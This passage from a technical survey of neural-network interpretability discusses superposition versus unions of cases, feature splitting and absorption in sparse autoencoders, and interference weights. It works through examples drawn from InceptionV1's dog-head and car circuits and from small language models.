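These formulas describe only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the method to the whole range and found that about 85 per cent of neurons respond to unrelated concepts at some level of activation, compared with 31 per cent at the strongest activations. Weak activations may account for part of the increase, because their formulas are often lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that fit nearly every picture. Still, a neuron that is a clean union when strongly active can respond to a mixture of other things at weaker activations.

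A better search for formulas would not remove the main limitation, which is that an OR describes what activates a neuron but not what the network does with the activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method guaranteed to find the best formula, but notes that such formulas capture superposition only partially.

### Do later neurons separate the cases?

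A neuron's output alone cannot show which case activated it, because the neuron sends a single number through the same outgoing weights either way. Later neurons can separate the cases only by also using other neurons in the layer.

A layer of two neurons is enough to show this. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three features that are each 0 or 1, with only one present at a time. The neurons compute

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = b + c.$$

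Neuron 1 has equal positive weights from $a$ and $b$, like a neuron for two poses or for dogs and cars. One possible next layer has two neurons,

$$U = h_1, \qquad V = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1),$$

and another has three,

$$r_a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad r_b = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1), \qquad r_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1).$$

| Feature present | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $U$ | $V$ | $r_a$ | $r_b$ | $r_c$ |
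|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The incoming weights are the same in both networks. With the first set of outgoing weights, the next layer responds identically to $a$ and $b$, so neuron 1 works as a union. With the second set, the next layer recovers three features from two neurons, which is superposition.

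The example also shows that being able to recover a distinction from a layer is weaker evidence than the network using it. Neuron 2 is active for $b$ but not for $a$, so the layer's activations differ between them in both networks, although the first network doesn't use the difference. Shi and colleagues point out a similar gap in the theory of computation in superposition. In some random one-layer networks, a decoder can read off the AND of every pair of inputs, even though nobody trained the networks to compute it. A trained decoder may therefore find distinctions that the network never uses.

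Failing to recover the difference is more informative. If neuron 2 had no weight from $b$, then $a$ and $b$ would both produce the activations $(1, 0)$, and no later layer could separate them.

Such permanent merging can happen to unrelated features too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, and the model has to predict the next word, which is different for each feature. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours a neuron that responds to two. This neuron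 is polysemantic by the 2020 glossary, but nothing is in superposition, because the model keeps no information that distinguishes the two features.

The two motifs can occur together. Shi and colleagues define superposition by what a decoder could recover from the layer, so $a$ and $b$ are in superposition in both networks, including the one that uses neuron 1 as a union. A union is instead a property of the connections between layers. A neuron can therefore belong to a layer that stores two cases in superposition, while the later neurons that read from it respond to both cases in the same way.

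ImageNet's labels give some indication of whether to expect a union or a superposition in InceptionV1. Huskies facing left and huskies facing right belong to the same class, so the network loses nothing by merging them permanently. Because minivans belong to a different class, the network has to keep them distinct from huskies until the end, though not necessarily through the neurons the two share.

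### Does the feature stay whole in a larger dictionary?

An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of features it learns, and researchers choose the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model. The one with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few other symbols. The one with 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

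*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting formally. If $\theta$ is the set of inputs that activate a broad feature, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for the narrower ones, then

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r,$$

with almost no overlap between the narrower sets. This is also a description of a union over cases. A small dictionary for mixed4c might contain one feature for dog heads, and a larger one might contain a feature for each pose, although the network is the same.

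The training objective can favour such a split even if the network has an invariant feature. Suppose every dog head produces the pattern $u$, and its pose adds $+0.5p$ for left or $-0.5p$ for right, where $u$ and $p$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The table compares three dictionaries by reconstruction error plus 0.1 times total activity, ignoring the slight shrinkage that this activity penalty causes.

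| Features in the dictionary | Active for one head | Error | Total activity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head in any pose | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Dog head, plus one feature for each pose | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Left-facing dog head, right-facing dog head | 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.112 |

The second dictionary matches the way the patterns were built, but an autoencoder that limits the number of active features would favour the third, which gives a perfect reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. A shortage of features is the main thing that discourages the split, because the extra feature could have represented something else.

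Shi and colleagues report an extreme case from Makelov and others. The artificial data came from exactly two features in 100 dimensions, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. So splitting alone is poor evidence that a network represents the cases separately.

Comparing how split features affect the output can still reveal a real difference in use. In the base64 example, the feature for digits predicts that another digit is unlikely to come next. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. So the split features affect the output differently, which an arbitrary division of one feature would not explain.

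Large dictionaries also combine features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a real dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary size and advise researchers to choose one that suits the task. A large dictionary could therefore contain features such as "fluffy white dog facing left", even if the network handles fur and pose separately.

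Leask and colleagues also distinguish new features from finer versions of old ones. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. More similar features tended to increase it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. In the dog-head example above, each oriented head has a similarity of 0.89 to the general one and would count as a finer version. In the four-neuron code used earlier for cars and dogs, the car has a similarity of only 0.5 to each dog feature and would count as new. The threshold varies between models, and they used 0.4 for another language model.

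Features can also be compared by when they are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two learned features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active together. In their idealized model of splitting, all the pieces share the original feature's direction and differ only in when they are active. If a piece carries a share $s$ of the original's squared activity, the similarity between its activity and the original's is $\sqrt{s}$. If a general dog-head feature split into two equally common poses, each would have a similarity of 0.71 to it, while a pose that carried a tenth of the squared activity would have a similarity of 0.32.

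They also compare features by their effects on the network's output, which sounds like the criterion of use. If the rest of the network is linear, this measure equals

$$\text{similarity in activity} \times \text{cosine between the two effects}.$$

If two cases never occur together, the first factor is zero, so the result is zero even if their effects are identical. Testing whether a network treats two poses, or a dog and a car, alike would require the second factor alone.

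### Features with gaps

A related problem, called absorption, can make a union look incomplete. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia. Anything about India is also about Asia, but an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for India and another for everything in Asia except India.

Suppose 1 per cent of image positions show a husky's head and 9 per cent show another dog's. If the dictionary has a general dog-head feature and an additional husky feature, a husky activates both, and the average activity is $0.09 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.11$. If the husky feature's direction includes the dog-head direction, the general feature can be inactive for huskies without making the reconstruction less accurate, and the average activity falls to 0.10. A researcher might then conclude that the network does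 not treat huskies as dogs, although only the dictionary leaves them out of the general feature.

Absorption also occurs in trained models. Shi and colleagues summarize experiments by Chanin and others on the language model Gemma-2-2B, in which a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". A feature for "short" itself activated instead, and removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent and rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and the experiments covered only first-letter spelling.

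The opposite error, called hedging, occurs when a dictionary has too few features and merges correlated ones. So a large dictionary can divide one feature into cases, and a small one can make separate features look like a union.

*C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as one problem, in which part of a feature's signal ends up in a second learned direction. It adds a training penalty to discourage this duplication. The penalty may give cleaner dictionaries, but it makes wholeness a less useful criterion, because a dictionary trained to avoid splits is more likely to contain a single dog-head feature whatever the network does.

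Measuring splitting in an existing dictionary would be more neutral. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a test from the first-letter experiments. The test starts with the learned feature that best detects a letter, then checks whether adding more features raises the detector's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.) The same test would work for dog heads. If one feature of mixed4c detected heads in either pose nearly as well as two did, the dictionary would not have split the union.

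### Applying the criteria to three neurons

The third neuron in the table is the double-curve detector of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations.

| Criterion | Dog-head neuron | Dog neurons that respond to cars | Double-curve neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shared | Not shared | Unclear |
| Use | Probably alike | Dog reportedly recovered, car untested | Untested |
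| Recovery | Probably possible | Probably possible | Possible |
| Wholeness | A similar feature stays whole | Untested | Splits mainly into two curves |

Treating recovery as enough to establish superposition would misclassify the dog-head neuron, the standard example of a union. Bozoukov found that mixed4c still has features for animals facing or positioned to the left or right, and suggests that the network passes them on from mixed4b by something like copying. So the layer probably records a dog's pose even though the dog-head neuron does not.

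The evidence on whether a union is a single feature comes from Bozoukov's animal-face feature, which receives input from both poses and remained one feature in a dictionary of 8,192. The limit on active features favors splitting, so the fact that it stayed whole is stronger evidence. But this feature is not the dog-head neuron, and the same dictionary could contain separate face features for each pose.

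For the dog neurons that also respond to cars, only the criterion of meaning gives a definite answer. Other car neurons in mixed4d probably make it possible to tell a car from a dog, but they would do so even if the dog neurons' response to cars were useless. The case for superposition depends on whether later neurons use that response, which nobody appears to have tested.

Meaning alone cannot always distinguish a union from a superposition. The double-curve neuron's two cases are both curves, which suggests a union, but no simple description covers their two orientations and excludes those in between. Its decomposition is clearer evidence of superposition, because the autoencoder in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* split the neuron mainly into one curve detector for each orientation. Separating the orientations can also be useful in later layers, since a circle detector must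 respond to each orientation of curve at a different place on the circle.

The most direct test is how later neurons use the neuron, but the result can differ from one later neuron to another. Olah and colleagues call a later neuron that relies on an earlier one its client. A client that detects fluffy fur might respond equally to both poses of a dog, while one that detects a whole animal walking to the left might combine the dog-head neuron with one of the pose features. The dog-head neuron would then be a union for the first client and part of a pose code for the second. Comparing the activations of mixed4d on photographs of dogs and their mirror images, at mirrored positions, would show how many neurons there respond equally to both poses and how many respond differently. Changing only the dog-head neuron's activation would then show which of them depend on it.

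## Can weights still be read when features overlap?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a problem in which 25 possible connections between two polysemantic neurons share one grid of weights. Recovered features seem to solve only part of this problem. If each feature has one meaning, the formula $n_1 W n_2^{\top}$ gives a separate number for every pair of features, which researchers now call a virtual weight. But the features still share neurons, so a weight that is useful for one pair also produces virtual weights between others.

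### One useful connection and 24 useless ones

Take the earlier code with four neurons, in which four dog features, such as a snout or an ear, have a neuron each and a car has the pattern $c = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Let the next layer have the same layout, with four breeds of dog on a neuron each and a minivan with the pattern $m = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Suppose the only useful connection runs from car to minivan, with a strength of 1. The simplest matrix that provides it is

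$$W = c^{\top} m,$$

in which all 16 weights are 0.25. Someone who read this matrix neuron by neuron would see every dog feature weakly exciting every breed, and no sign of a car. The formula for virtual weights does find the car, along with much else:

| From | To minivan | To each breed |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each dog feature | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Of the 25 virtual weights, 24 have no use. For example, a snout raises the minivan feature's input by 0.5. Choosing a different $W$ doesn't solve this, because the car's pattern is half the sum of the four dog patterns. If the virtual weight from car to minivan is 1, the four from the dog features to the minivan must add up to 2. A negative constant in the next layer can stop a single snout from activating the minivan feature, but the constant is not part of the virtual weights, so the weight from snout to minivan is still 0.5.

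Olah called this weight superposition in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. In his account, each ideal connection between two features adds its own matrix to the real weights, as $c^{\top} m$ does here. The interference between two connections is the overlap of their source features multiplied by the overlap of their target features. If the network also has a connection of strength 1 from dog feature 1 to breed 1, its interference with the car connection is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the virtual weight from car to minivan to 1.25. Olah points out that interference between connections can sometimes help, whereas interference between features always seems harmful.

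### Interference weights in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem in a network where they knew what the weights should be. Their informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which they call very preliminary, reuses the 2022 toy network, which squeezes features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them, but examines the connections instead of the directions. Each output should depend only on its own feature, so the ideal virtual weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The actual virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^{\top}W$.

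The first network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2 per cent of the time. Of the 10,000 entries in $U$, 9,900 should be zero, but they can't all be, because with only 20 dimensions $U$ has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues. If every feature connects to itself with weight 1, the eigenvalues add up to 100, so their squares add up to at least $20 \times 5^2 = 500$. The squares of all the entries in $U$ have the same sum. The 100 useful weights account for 100 of this, leaving at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, which gives them a typical size of at least about 0.2.

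The note gives two definitions of an interference weight:

- the difference between the actual virtual weight and the ideal one;
- a virtual weight that the network could lose without an increase in its loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.

If an ideal weight is 1 and the actual one is 0.8, the difference of −0.2 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is real, since removing it would make the network worse. The first definition requires the ideal weights, which nobody has for a real network. The second can be applied with only the network and its data, but testing every pair of features takes a great deal of computation when there are millions of features.

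Comparing two networks is another way to separate real weights from interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a second network from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight in one against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were independent between them. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree. Agreement would not prove that a connection is useful, because correlated features can also lead separate networks to similar overlaps.

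In the first toy network, one could simply ignore the small weights. This is harder in real networks. For the base64 feature in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, useful and useless weights overlap in size. To reproduce this, Olah, Turner and Conerly built a second toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, whose ideal weights varied between 0 and 1 instead of all being 1. Some useful weights were then smaller than some interference weights, so no cut-off could separate them. They could not find a version that kept this overlap and the other properties they wanted until the end of training. The same problem would arise in the car example if a useful connection had a strength of 0.3, because the useless connection from a snout to a minivan has a strength of 0.5.

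An appendix questions whether a network's weights are a sum of separate connections. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them in opposite directions in one dimension, as $h = x_1 - x_2$. A single weight of 2 gives $2x_1 - 2x_2$, which doubles both. But the 2023 account would add a weight of $2 \times 1 \times 1$ for the first feature and $2 \times (-1) \times (-1)$ for the second, for a total of 4. When two connections can share a weight like this, their combination is more like a maximum than a sum. InceptionV1's neurons cannot hold opposite signs after a ReLU, so this extreme case does not arise between them, but the note also describes partial sharing.

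### "IN" and "utions"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a network trained on real text. Their one-layer model has about 2.9 million parameters and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 4,096. Everything passes through a shared channel of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, so the connections between tokens and features have to overlap. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for each original parameter.

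One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make the predictions worse, so training should have made it large only as a side effect of other connections.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct weight $w$ to output token $j$, it is

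$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. Suppose the source has an activity of 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 then scores 0.00002, and a weight of 0.2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.005. The second weight is a tenth of the size but 250 times as effective, because raising the score of an almost impossible token makes little difference.

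Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, as in the second definition above. It has a sign, so it separates useful weights from harmful ones, but it takes far more computation.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, after "T". Size was sometimes a good guide. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters it should predict, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic script.

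Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while helpful and harmful weights mixed in the middle of the range. Many weights did almost nothing:

| Least effective weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent.

However, this did not produce a model that people could read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Even under a strict statistical test, this suggests that tens of millions of the 331 million weights do something useful. Most help very little, and Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. But that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters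 in the original model. They conclude that finding the interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient", and that researchers also need a better set of features.

### Following one input at a time

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile avoided most of the problem by giving up on descriptions that hold for every input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the connection from source $s$ to target $t$ is

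$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weight. An inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weights. On a photograph of a car without a dog, the virtual weights from the four dog features to the minivan would drop out of the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues used this to trace how a model completes an invented acronym. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", they found separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer "DAG". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. When this transcoder replaced the corresponding parts of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To keep the original output for a particular prompt, the researchers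 add the transcoder's errors back into the graph.

A graph for one prompt does not show what the circuit does on the next one. To get a general picture, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the source feature and $j$ the target. If the car feature is fully active whenever the minivan feature is active, its virtual weight of 1 stays at 1. If the snout feature is fully active at only 1 per cent of the positions where the minivan feature is active, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.005. For a feature that predicts the names of games, this correction removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. It also moved some connections with extremely small virtual weights up the list, so the ranking depended more on which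 features occur together than on the weights.

The correction also handles inhibition badly, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. This would be a serious drawback for the dog-head circuit. When the left-facing pathway successfully suppresses the right-facing neuron, that neuron's activation is zero, so it adds nothing to the average. The corrected weight therefore reflects less of the inhibition as the inhibition becomes more effective.

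A cross-layer transcoder may also make a circuit look shallower than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. In InceptionV1, a method with this fault might connect eyes and snouts directly to the final dog-head neuron and leave out the separate pose features in between.

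### Dividing up the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the reasoning: if gradient descent writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, that is a natural place to look for them. The newest version of the method, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

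$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. The matrix $c^{\top}m$ in the car example is one such piece. It reads the car and writes the minivan, so one description would replace the 25 virtual weights.

A second small network learns which pieces matter for each input. Training then requires that the output stay the same when the other pieces are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. Testing different combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both then makes no difference, but removing only one does, so the method has to count them as important. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues remove pieces at random and also search for the combinations that change the output most.

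They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces were used overall, with an average of 205 used at each token. They also edited some pieces by hand to change the model's predictions about emotions.

The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when pieces were removed at random, and to 2.94 when only the pieces marked as important for each input remained. The original model had reached that loss after 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition withstood a 20-step search for harmful removals moderately well, but extending the search to 160 steps raised the divergence from the original model's predictions from 0.83 to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but they describe the decomposition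 as "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps.

They also saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the piece's direction or against it. This looks like the example in the appendix by Olah, Turner and Conerly, where one shared weight doubles two features stored in opposite directions. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on pieces that are important too often, to make the method more likely to split them.

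### Training with few weights

In November 2025 OpenAI returned to a version of the 2020 suggestion to train networks without polysemantic neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a feature over many other neurons.

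To measure the benefit, they took 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The clearest circuit determines whether a quotation should close with a single or a double mark, using only nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, which is a small union over cases. Another distinguishes the two kinds, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues also used their explanation of a circuit that counts nested brackets to predict a failure. That circuit averages over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and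 the full model did fail in this way.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability, and some concepts are still spread over several neurons. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls sparse weights a straightforward way to be sure there are no interference weights, but at "a terrible cost". Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to a feature in the first carry over to the second. This partly worked in two early tests.

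Small circuits can be misleading, however. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the reduction in size, then used the same pruning method on a nonsensical task in which the model had to answer "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible pronoun task. It had apparently assembled a circuit that the model did not use. Elsewhere, a neuron distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. Drori attributes these problems to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

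Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without extracting circuits. They set a weight to zero, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to hold up on ten new samples of text.

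| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no short explanation of this kind. The test would suit the dog-head circuit because it could show whether a weight from a neuron that detects left-facing heads matters mainly where a dog's head faces left.

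For image networks, the closest evidence is less encouraging. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The remaining weights separated more cleanly into groups, but the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. Before pruning, these circuits contained 15 per cent of the nodes on average, and with the main pruning method they grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Zhang removed the weights after training had already determined how the network represented its features, so an image network trained with sparse weights from the start might behave differently.

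### What this means for the dog-head and car circuits

The 2020 readings used neurons, a choice that recent work partly supports. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce how the language model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, roughly as few as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured a layer's final output instead of the activations just after its non-linear step. That difference alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. InceptionV1's neurons also come just after a non-linear step, the ReLU. But a small circuit for one task does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning on other inputs.

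Even if the neurons were pure, many of the published grids would be virtual weights, because they multiply out a convolution and the bottleneck before it. The car detector in mixed4c gets its input from mixed4b's 512 neurons through a bottleneck of 24 channels. Each of those neurons has only 24 weights into the bottleneck, and these determine its grids to all 64 neurons on the 5×5 branch. If a wheel neuron and an unrelated neuron have similar weights into the bottleneck, they will have similar grids to the car detector. The second grid could be large without being useful, just like the weight from "IN" to "utions". Researchers usually read the largest weights first, which doesn't filter out such grids.

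The union in the dog-head circuit is probably real. The left-facing and right-facing neurons have different, mirrored grids of weights to the final neuron, so the network must be keeping them separate before that point. The inhibition between the pathways is less certain, because it links two features that are rarely active in the same place, and large weights between such features are often interference. But negative weights can matter. In Turner and colleagues' model, the most effective weights into a feature for line breaks included negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Measuring how much the loss rises without the inhibition would show whether the dog-head circuit depends on it.

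In the car circuit, a weight can be useful and also cause interference. The weights of 0.25 in the worked example connect the car to the minivan, but they also connect every dog feature to every breed. Likewise, a positive weight from the car detector to a dog neuron in mixed4d could help carry the car signal forward while producing a false dog signal. We could tell which effect matters more from the weight's helpfulness, but not from its size and sign.

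The test proposed earlier, which removes only the connections from the car detector to the dog neurons, would measure this. Because of the bottleneck, no single parameter holds such a connection, so researchers could instead run mixed4d twice on each photograph, once normally and once with the car detector's output set to zero. They would pass the dog neurons' activations from the second run and all other activations from the first to the rest of the network, then check whether the loss on photographs of cars rises.
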